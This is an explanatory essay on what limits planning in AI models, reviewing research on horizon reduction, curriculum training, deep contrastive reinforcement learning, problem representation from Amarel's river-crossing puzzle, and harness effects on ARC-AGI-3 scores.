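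If the models with unchanged training kept improving with compute and caught up with the others, compute would be enough. If the models trained on a different mixture of experience stayed well ahead at every size, that mixture would matter more than compute. If only the models trained with a different objective stayed ahead, the objective would matter more.

The rate of improvement would matter as much as which set was ahead. Suppose the models can plan five steps ahead at the start. If each tenfold increase in compute added two steps, a thousandfold increase would take them to 11 steps. If each tenfold increase doubled the number of steps instead, they would reach 40.

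## How much do training objectives and schedules matter?

Besides mixing easy and hard graph puzzles, researchers have tried to improve training by changing the objective, the order of tasks, and the horizon. Some of the clearest results come from simulated robots, because researchers can generate almost unlimited experience for them and test whether more of it helps.

### Robots that stop improving

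In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods that learn from a fixed collection of recordings. The agent has to learn to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible, without trying anything out for itself. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes into place. In two others, the arm solves Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours, on boards of 20 and 24 buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze.

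Scripts produced the recordings by moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking around at random. The collections ranged from one million transitions (an action and its result) to one billion, which is 1,000 times the usual size. Park and colleagues also removed other sources of difficulty by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out goals unlike those in the recordings.

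Even with a billion transitions, no method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely with the eight cubes. Success rates often stopped rising far below 100%. Enlarging one method's networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks, but the scores still levelled off and sometimes fell. Other architectures, learning rates and batch sizes made little difference.

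Gaps in the recordings probably don't explain the failures, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects after training on recordings from the same scripts. A still larger network might have done better with slower training, but the largest one already took eight days to train. The experiment shows that increasing network size helped little within the range the researchers could practically train, but it doesn't show what would happen at much larger sizes.

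### The combination lock

Park and colleagues suspected that the horizon was the cause and built a toy task to test this. The task, called a combination lock, is a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the end, so it has to memorise the right action for every state.

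Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow from it. In temporal-difference learning, the network doesn't wait for the end of the attempt to find out. It learns to match a target made from its own next estimate:

target = reward for this step + estimated value of the best next action

Any error in the next estimate passes into this one, which may add its own error. Suppose a lock has 512 states and every update adds an error of 0.1 points in the same direction. The estimate at the start depends on a chain of about 512 updates, so it is wrong by about 51 points. If each target instead adds up the real rewards over 64 steps before using an estimate, the chain has eight updates and the error is 0.8 points.

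The experiment compared one-step and 64-step versions of the same algorithm on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, the one-step version's performance declined faster than the 64-step version's. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and they got worse with distance from the end. A developer who checked only how well the network matched its targets would have missed this problem. Larger networks and slower learning barely helped.

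Next-word prediction avoids this problem because the target is a real word from the text. Common reinforcement learning methods for language models also avoid it by scoring whole attempts instead of building one estimate on another, but this gives them much less feedback per step.

### Shortening the horizon

Using real rewards over several steps also helped on many of the robot tasks when network size and the rest of the training stayed the same. Splitting the policy into two levels, as the hierarchical planners do, helped on a different set of tasks, because neither level has to learn how every distant goal affects the next small movement. Methods without this split made almost no progress with the eight cubes.

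Park and colleagues combined both changes in a method called SHARSA. Its upper level proposes several subgoals like those in the recordings and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The lower level imitates recorded actions that led to similar subgoals. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks.

This is strong evidence against simply scaling up the standard methods, since the changes achieved what a 35-fold increase in network size could not. But SHARSA did not master all four tasks either, even with a billion transitions, and extra data sometimes made it worse. It has only two levels, so errors can still build up on long enough tasks.

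### Longer tasks for language models

Language models are harder to train on longer tasks, even if the extra steps are no harder than the others. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that had the same decision rules and differed only in how many actions they required. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The models had more chances to go wrong before they succeeded, and credit assignment was harder.

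*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses Sudoku puzzles that take at least 5, 10 or 15 moves and give a reward only at the end. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it completes H moves without a mistake with probability p^H. At p = 0.9, it would succeed in 59% of attempts at 5 moves, 35% at 10 and 21% at 15. Consistent with this calculation, useful feedback became scarcer in the experiments as the puzzles got longer.

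The choice of training algorithm also seemed to matter. The agent took more and more unnecessary turns when trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. It stayed close to the shortest solution when trained with an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. But GRPO also used more random sampling during training, which may explain part of the difference.

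In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim and colleagues tried two ways of shortening the horizon, larger actions and subgoals. A larger action in Sudoku might fill in several squares at once. They report that these changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to free a blocked car. Models trained with a shorter horizon also did better on longer versions of the tasks.

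*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links this kind of transfer to a property called invariance to planning. A policy has this property if it takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the route. For example, if the best road from Paris to Rome goes through Lyon, a driver should leave Paris the same way whether the destination is Lyon or Rome. A driver who knows this can reach Rome after learning only the shorter trips, from Paris to Lyon and from Lyon to Rome.

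Models can also fail to transfer to longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained to imitate examples of 4-step tasks completed all new 4-step tasks, but only 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks, even though it could see the full state.

Rewarding intermediate progress can produce large gains. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on web tasks from 6.4% to 43.0% with a training method that rewards milestones. The comparison covers the whole training procedure, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the milestone rewards. Another study suggests why denser feedback helps. On a set of hard problems, the method in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning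 via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) made about 95% of the model's attempts usable for training, compared with about 0.2% when only the final result was rewarded.

Training on longer attempts isn't always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared computer-terminal agents trained on attempts of different lengths. On one task, the agent trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the agent trained with a limit of 16,000 succeeded in three and took almost twice as many rounds. On another task, the 16,000-token agent often wrote a working program and then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from mistakes. Eight attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the results suggest that a model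 also has to learn when to stop.

### Chaining short problems

Long training tasks are expensive to create, but a program can make them by joining short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) did this with primary-school maths problems. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. In the next problem, a wallet costs ten times that answer, and Betty needs another $5 to buy it. In the last, James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right.

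Before Motwani and colleagues trained it, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved about 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Solving chains therefore seems to require an extra skill, which is keeping track of earlier answers and using them correctly. They trained the model first on single problems, then on progressively longer chains of two to five. The table compares its accuracy on new chains with the results of other training schedules that used the same compute.

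| Training | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| All lengths mixed | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Gradually longer chains | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Mixing all lengths in training worked well on graph puzzles but very badly on these chained problems. One possible reason is that the graph network was trained on the correct answer to every puzzle, while this model could learn only from its own successful attempts. But mixed training also made the model much worse at two-problem chains, which it had trained on. The training run may have had a problem that other settings would have fixed, so the result is weak evidence against mixing in general.

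The advantage of gradual training should grow with the number of steps in a task. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. It will complete 20 steps about once in a million attempts, so it almost never gets a reward. If it has learned to complete the first 19 steps 80% of the time, and gets the new step right half the time, it succeeds in 40% of attempts.

Motwani and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model. The experience needed grows exponentially with task length if training starts on full-length tasks, but only polynomially if the tasks get longer gradually. Rewarding every step has a similar benefit. The proof assumes that each extra step requires a separate skill and that the model doesn't forget earlier skills.

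Some of the improvement transferred to other tasks. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on geometry and on a simulation game fell slightly. The trained model also solved more chains of six to eight problems than the original did, even when both models had 128 attempts. This suggests training taught it something new, instead of only making existing solutions more likely.

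More compute can partly make up for a shortage of long examples. When Motwani and colleagues replaced some of the long chains with short ones, the model could still do about as well with more training. *R-Horizon* (2025) independently joins problems in a similar way and describes this as a way to create long training tasks with few resources.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied gradual training to the much longer task of reproducing the results of research papers, which can take an agent 12 hours, by raising the time limit in stages. Their 106-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 on a test of this skill, compared with 51.3 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. This isn't clear evidence that training matters more than size, because KLong had learned from thousands of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 69.8. Learning from those attempts, cut into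 overlapping pieces that fit in the model's context, added 17.3 points, while gradually raising the time limit added only 6.7.

### How many long examples a model needs

Motwani and colleagues started with a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so nobody knows how much planning was in its training data. To control this, *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used models trained from scratch on an invented crafting game. The model starts with some materials, including useless ones, and has to combine the right ones into a target item. It has to learn the recipes during training. For example, crystalgrain and glowfern make a quartz solution, which may be an ingredient in something else.

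Short tasks took 1 to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more. Every model was trained for the same number of updates. The table shows how many test tasks each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Training examples | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| All short, 5% of medium | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All short and medium, 5% of long | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
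| All short and medium, 50% of long | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

Models that knew every individual step still could not reliably complete longer tasks. Adding a few medium examples raised success on medium tasks from 0.83% to 51.88%, but performance on long tasks improved much less. Men and colleagues report that training on 5% of the long examples raised success on long tasks from 0% to 11.46%. A fairer starting point is 2.71%, the success rate of a model trained on all the short and medium examples. Good performance on long tasks required a much larger share of the long examples.

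The quality of the examples mattered too. When the examples contained twice as many poor solutions as good ones, success on medium and long tasks fell almost to zero. Examples that explained how each action would change the situation raised the average success rate on long tasks by 46 percentage points, compared with examples that gave only the actions. The explanations also made the examples longer, so learning from them took more compute.

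Reinforcement learning could improve these models only where earlier training had given them enough to build on, and it was unnecessary where they already did well. Feedback from a teacher model on every token worked in a wider range of cases than the reinforcement learning method GRPO. But a teacher that had learned different recipes could damage the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it.

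### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

For planning, reinforcement learning may differ from imitation mostly in the data, even though the objectives look very different. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents planning as finding a path through a graph whose connections the model has to learn. For example, each point could be an arrangement of toy blocks, and each connection a legal move. The model first imitates paths from random walks. Then a policy-gradient method (GRPO is one) makes rewarded paths more likely.

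In the theory, the model chooses each step using only its current point u and its target t. Let N(t, u, k) be the number of times that training paths with target t go from u to k. The model that imitates these paths best chooses k with probability

N(t, u, k) / (sum of N(t, u, k′) over every possible next point k′).

If eight of ten training paths through u to t turn left at u, a model that imitates them turns left there 80% of the time when heading to t. If no training path to t passes through u, the model's choice there doesn't affect its training score. Imitation therefore doesn't reward the model for joining a known path from A to B with another from B to C.

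Wang and colleagues prove that when a valid path earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one earns 0, the policy-gradient objective is the same as imitating the valid paths the model has just produced. Its advantage over imitating the original data comes from exploration, which adds valid paths that were not in that data. In their experiments, exploration improved accuracy on new pairs of points, while more imitation of the original paths reduced it. This supports the view that planning is limited by experience, because imitation works better when the model can collect better data.

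However, this kind of training also reduces the variety of solutions. Suppose two routes are equally good and the model tries the left one six times in ten. The left route gets six rewards and the right one four, so the model becomes even more likely to go left, and nothing in the reward corrects the imbalance. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, variety never recovers, even after the model solves every training problem. In their experiments, the model ended up with a single path for each pair of points, and continued training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A model that produces only one route also has no alternative if that route is blocked.

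A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This preserves variety but limits the model's accuracy, especially if it started out poor. Wang and colleagues got better results with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step. Their model kept many good routes and was more accurate on new pairs when they rewarded it for reaching the target and penalised every impossible move. It failed almost completely when they rewarded it only at the end of a valid path.

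But their version of Q-learning builds each estimate on the next one, like the one-step method that failed on long combination locks. Their main experiments used a one-layer network and a densely connected graph of 100 points, where most paths can be short. It is therefore unclear whether the benefit would hold on long tasks.

### When deeper networks help

More compute can improve results greatly when the training objective is suitable. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot explores without demonstrations or rewards. A network learns to distinguish states that followed an action in the same attempt from states in other attempts. It represents each action and each possible goal as a point, and actions end up close to the goals they tend to lead to. The method doesn't build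 value estimates on other value estimates.

Networks for this kind of task usually have two to five layers. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied scores by two to five on robot arm tasks, by more than 20 in some long mazes and by more than 50 on some tasks with a humanoid robot. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal, so a fiftyfold gain means the 4-layer network kept the robot near its goal for at most 20 steps.

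Performance often jumped at a certain network depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 layers it walked there. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze.

Some of these gains involve planning. In one maze, the robot had to start by moving away from the goal. A 4-layer network scored positions by their straight-line distance from the goal, even through a wall, while a 64-layer network learned the shape of the maze. In another test, the robot trained only on goals up to 3 units away. The 4-layer network reached goals only as far as 4 units away, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest goal, about 6 units away.

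The benefit of extra layers depended on the training objective. Temporal-difference methods gained nothing beyond 4 layers on the same kinds of task, and some got worse. The benefit also depended on the training data. A deep network learned much more than a shallow one from data collected while another deep network controlled the robot, but both learned equally little when the robot was controlled by a shallow network, which explored less. Depth also brought little benefit when the agent learned from fixed recordings, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that contrastive learning was one of the standard methods that levelled off.

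### Planning techniques or general methods

Which view this evidence supports depends on how general the successful changes are. Adding up rewards over several steps works on almost any reinforcement learning task, as does gradually making tasks longer. Contrastive learning needs no knowledge of mazes or robot arms. All three methods are compatible with Sutton's argument for general methods, and they make additional compute more useful.

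Larger actions and subgoals are less general if a person has to choose them, like the halfway mark on the map, but SHARSA learns to propose its own subgoals. Chained problems fall in between, because a program can join them automatically but needs short problems with checkable answers that fit together. A plan to reorganise a company is harder to divide into such problems, because a bad decision may look good for months.

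The sceptics are right that some standard objectives stopped benefiting from scale. Supporters of compute can reply that the remedies were fairly simple, and that laboratories have good reason to look for them when their models stop improving. The two sides disagree about whether the next plateau will also have a simple remedy. The tasks that SHARSA still can't fully solve would be a good test.

Most of these experiments give each method the same data or the same network, but not the same total compute. Motwani and colleagues did match training compute, but only for one small model and chains of up to five problems. A better test would give every method the same total compute, including the compute for generating attempts, running any teacher model and finding a good schedule. Researchers would repeat the test with several compute budgets and task lengths, and measure how much more compute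 the standard method needs to match the improved one.

If the standard method needed the same multiple of the improved method's compute at every plan length, compute would remain the main limit, as with the two-level robot planners. If it needed 3 times as much at 10 steps, 30 times at 20 and 300 times at 30, the extra compute would soon exceed any budget, and the objective or schedule would be the limit. The test should also include unfamiliar kinds of task for which nobody has prepared subgoals or shorter versions. If the improved method were no better than the standard one on those tasks, it would probably have taught the models to continue a familiar procedure for longer, which falls far short of general planning.

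## How much does the representation of the task matter?

Describing a planning problem differently can make it far easier to search. The classic example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river. Their boat holds two people and can't cross empty. The missionaries on either bank get eaten if the cannibals there outnumber them. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Saul Amarel reformulated this puzzle five times and showed that each change made it easier to solve.

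### One puzzle, several descriptions

The obvious description names everyone and records which bank each person is on. Six people and a boat can each be on either bank, so there are 2⁷ = 128 states, as *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) points out. Amarel's first version had even more states because it treated getting into the boat as a separate action. He removed the extra states by proving that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too.

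It also makes no difference which of the cannibals crosses. Amarel's next version therefore only counts the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the left bank. In the state 310, for example, all three missionaries and one cannibal are on the left, and the boat is on the right. This leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, some of them unsafe. The puzzle takes at least 11 crossings, and one of the shortest solutions is:

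331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

The solution is symmetrical. If you subtract each state from 331 and read the list backwards, you get the same list. For example, the second state, 310, becomes 021, which is the second from the end. Amarel proved that every safe crossing has a mirror image of this kind, so a program only has to search to the middle and can work out the rest by subtraction.

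Amarel then plotted the states on a grid, with the number of missionaries on the left bank along one axis and the number of cannibals along the other. The safe states form a Z, because in each of them either all the missionaries are on the left bank, none are, or each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. A simple routine moves the group along the top or bottom of the Z, so the difficult part is getting from one to the other across the diagonal. This requires a missionary and a cannibal to row back together, a step that many people miss because it looks like a move backwards.

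Finally, Amarel defined six "macro-transitions", which are larger actions like those that made language models easier to train on Sudoku. Most of them carry out a whole series of crossings. With them, a solver has to consider at most k + 5 states, where k is the number of people the boat holds. The table compares the original puzzle with a larger one.

| Description | 3 of each, boat for 2 | 10 of each, boat for 4 |
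|---|---|---|
| Named people | 128 states | 2,097,152 states |
| Counts | 32 states | 242 states |
| Macro-transitions | at most 7 states | at most 9 states |

The saving grows with the size of the puzzle. Adding an eleventh missionary and an eleventh cannibal quadruples the number of states if the solver tracks each person by name. It adds 46 states if the solver only counts people, and none if it uses macro-transitions. More compute would let a program with the worst description solve somewhat larger puzzles, but it could never match a program with the best description as the puzzles grow.

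But a person found these descriptions. Amarel thought programs of the 1960s could have done some of the steps, such as switching from names to counts. He was less sure about the macro-transitions, which people could spot fairly easily once they had the grid. He argued that finding the best representation should be part of the problem solver's job. The 1978 notes discuss how a program could get from the puzzle's English text to Amarel's counts. They also say programmers should not give the program more information than a human solver would have.

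### Showing a model less

Language models are sensitive to representation too, even when they choose between only two actions. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Dong Nie and colleagues gave models tasks that took 4, 8 or 16 steps. Each step uses a tool on a table of data, for example to sort it or remove rows, and produces a new table. The model sees two possible instructions at each step and has to carry out the right one. It can make twice as many attempts as there are steps, and a rejected attempt leaves the tables unchanged.

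The full view includes the contents of every table made so far. The short view includes the names of all the tables but the contents of only those that the correct next step uses. The table below shows how many 16-step tasks each model completed out of 20.

| Model | Full view | Short view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 4-step tasks | 0 | 18 |
| 8 billion parameters, no training on these tasks | 0 | 16 |
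| 27 billion parameters, no training on these tasks | 16 | 20 |

The short view also reveals part of the answer, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. If the right instruction uses one table and the wrong instruction uses another, the model can choose the instruction whose table it can see. To find out how much this mattered, they showed the smallest model everything and also told it which tables the next step needed. It completed 7 of 20 tasks, compared with 19 when it got the same hint in the short view. When they instead showed it the two newest tables, a choice that doesn't depend on the right answer, it completed none.

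Knowing what is relevant explains some of the gain, and hiding the other tables explains more. Input length is probably not the main reason, because adding eight irrelevant tables made the input more than four times as long but only reduced success on 8-step tasks from 8 of 20 to 7 of 20.

The researchers also trained small models on 16-step tasks in one view and tested them in both. They repeated this three times. Every time, the models trained on the short view completed all 50 test tasks in that view and none in the full view. The models trained on the full view completed between 35 and 49 tasks in the full view and between 24 and 50 in the short one. Training on a mixture of the two views didn't solve the problem. One model trained this way completed 10 of 10 tasks in the short view and 1 of 10 in the full view.

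One explanation is that training on the short view taught the models to rely on the giveaway. But in another experiment, both instructions used the same table, so whether the table was visible did not reveal the right choice, which depended on whether the table contained a negative number. Models trained on the short view got all 100 of these choices right in that view, while models trained on the full view did no better than chance. This is the best evidence in the study that showing a model less can help it learn. However, the models trained on the short view got only 59 of the 100 choices right in the full view.

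The 27-billion-parameter model had much less trouble. It completed 16 of 20 long tasks in the full view without any training on them, although it needed about 23 attempts per task instead of 16. It is also newer, so its size may not be the only reason. After training on shortened descriptions in ScienceWorld, a simulator of science experiments, it chose the reference action 79% of the time on shortened descriptions and 77% of the time on full ones. Skills can therefore carry over from one view to another, at least for some models and tasks.

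### Games without instructions

Researchers can use the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to study how representation affects much stronger models. It contains 135 hand-designed puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does and how to win. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model solved half the games. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

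When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by the two models. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by the fourth step that one action turned a container, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that to copy a target pattern, it should turn the container and then dip it.

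ARC Prize describes the typical failure as one of compression. Opus 4.7 turned its observations into a simple but wrong theory of the game. GPT-5.5 sometimes produced the right theory but didn't settle on it, and kept comparing the game with others such as Tetris and Pong. In Amarel's terms, neither model had found a good description of the problem.

Later models improved quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Anthropic's Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. But these figures don't all come from the same harness.

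OpenAI had investigated the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history was longer than 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

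OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and long histories were summarised instead of cut off. The model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, considers such settings fair if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3.

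ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
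|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning helped Astra a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Thinking longer before each action partly substitutes for memory in a model that keeps forgetting its plans. The extra reasoning also saved money, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish a game.

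OpenAI's launch page gives only the 99.9% score in its summary of Astra's results. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, but the 99.9% matches the figure on ARC Prize's page. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both harnesses and label them clearly.

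### Harness or model?

A fairer comparison uses the standard harness for every model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that harness, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
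| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores of Anthropic's models rose too, from 0.18% for Opus 4.7 to 30% for Opus 5 and, according to Mowshowitz, 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. So most of the progress since spring would have happened without any change to the harness.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Replacing the model while keeping the standard harness accounts for 55 of those points, and then replacing the harness accounts for the other 37. In the reverse order, the harness adds 25 points on the public games and the model adds about 62. This second calculation is rough because it compares scores from different sets of games, and Sol did better on the public ones. The model matters more in either order, but replacing the harness also makes a large difference and requires no training.

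The harness may matter even more than this. Strands Agents, a project that makes general-purpose software for AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. If the two results cover similar games, a model from July could play almost perfectly with the right harness. Later gains on the standard harness would then partly reflect how well models play after losing their earlier reasoning.

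None of this shows whether compute produced the better models. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could include more compute, better objectives and more varied experience.

It is also unclear whether keeping the earlier reasoning helps because it is a better representation or because the models are used to it. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness tests them in a format they did not train on. The small models that failed at table tasks when the tables were presented in an unfamiliar way had a similar problem. Someone could separate the two explanations by training one copy of a model with its earlier reasoning and another with only its own notes, then testing both copies with both harnesses.

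Good design can also make up for a lack of compute. ARC Prize runs a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition for open-source systems that work offline under a strict compute limit. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. That is above GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness, though the competition may use different games. But entries are built specifically for the competition, so a high score is weak evidence that the same system could plan anything else.

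### Can models find their own representations?

People who think compute is enough can reasonably reply that stronger models will choose their own representations. Astra seems to do so already. ARC Prize found that it described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. If this is right, the Provider Adapter only kept Astra's own representation from being deleted, rather than giving it a better one.

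This is roughly what Amarel hoped problem solvers would do, and it weakens the claim that progress depends on people finding better ways to present each task. LeCun's proposal to learn abstract representations from video is also compatible with this result, because the network finds the representation itself by training on an objective that people design.

However, the standard harness let Astra choose what to write in its notes, and Astra still scored 37 points lower. A model that was very good at choosing representations should have written down most of what it needed. The notes may have been too short for that, or Astra may have had too little practice at writing them.

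The games are also unusually easy to describe. ARC Prize points out that their rules are fixed and their goals are closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. A player can often find out within a few moves that a theory is wrong. A manager planning a reorganisation may have thousands of facts about the company and no quick way to learn which ones matter. Searching for a good representation uses compute, just as searching for a good subgoal does.

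River-crossing puzzles would be a good test of the reply. Researchers could invent new rules and disguise the names so that a model can't recall a published solution. They could write each puzzle as a long story that names every traveller and includes irrelevant facts. One copy of the model would get only the story. Another would get a version that an expert had already reduced to counts and macro-transitions. A third would get the story and tools for keeping notes and writing programs. All three would have the same total compute, including any the third copy uses to look for a better description.

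The researchers would then add more travellers. A model that tracks every traveller by name would soon run out of compute, because each extra pair quadruples the number of states. The researchers would also repeat the test with larger models trained the same way, to see whether the third copy catches up with the second. If it did, more compute would be enough to produce good representations. If it fell further behind as the puzzles grew, people would still have to supply the representation or find a way to train models to look for one.

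The researchers could run a similar test on the table tasks by letting the model decide which tables to open, instead of hiding tables according to the right answer. The choice could matter a great deal for the 8-billion-parameter model, which completed none of the long tasks in the full view and 16 of 20 in the short view. The 27-billion-parameter model has much less to gain, because it already completed 16 with every table in view.

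## Is planning in current models general, and what produced it?

Newer models depend less on how people present a task, but this alone does not show that they have a general ability to plan. From 2022 to 2024, several studies concluded that language models could not plan at all.

### The early failures

Many early tests used Blocksworld, in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a widely used benchmark, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Language models could not solve even these reliably.

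Larger models did better at Blocksworld, but their scores fell almost to zero when researchers replaced the familiar words, which suggested that the models were recalling examples instead of planning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, argued that if this limit was fundamental, dangerous human-level AI was at least one major breakthrough away. Others thought the models failed because they made too many small mistakes, since even a 5% chance of error at each step would ruin more than half of all 15-step plans.

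Some of the tests were also unfair. In one disguised version of Blocksworld, an object could "feast" another, and another version used random strings that a person could hardly read. A trip-planning test asked for a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik. Those stays add up to 16 days, so the trip works only if each travel day counts towards two cities.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, then did much better on both ordinary and disguised Blocksworld. The essay's author added a note calling this significant evidence that language models can reason generally.

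### Matching the classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested newer models on much harder tasks. It used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. A domain is a set of rules that many tasks share, such as the rules of Blocksworld. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

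Each model received the rules in a formal language that lists what every action requires and changes. It also got two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and had to write out the whole plan, which a separate program checked. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners, which search explicitly, for up to 30 minutes per task. The best of these, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain they solved.

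| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
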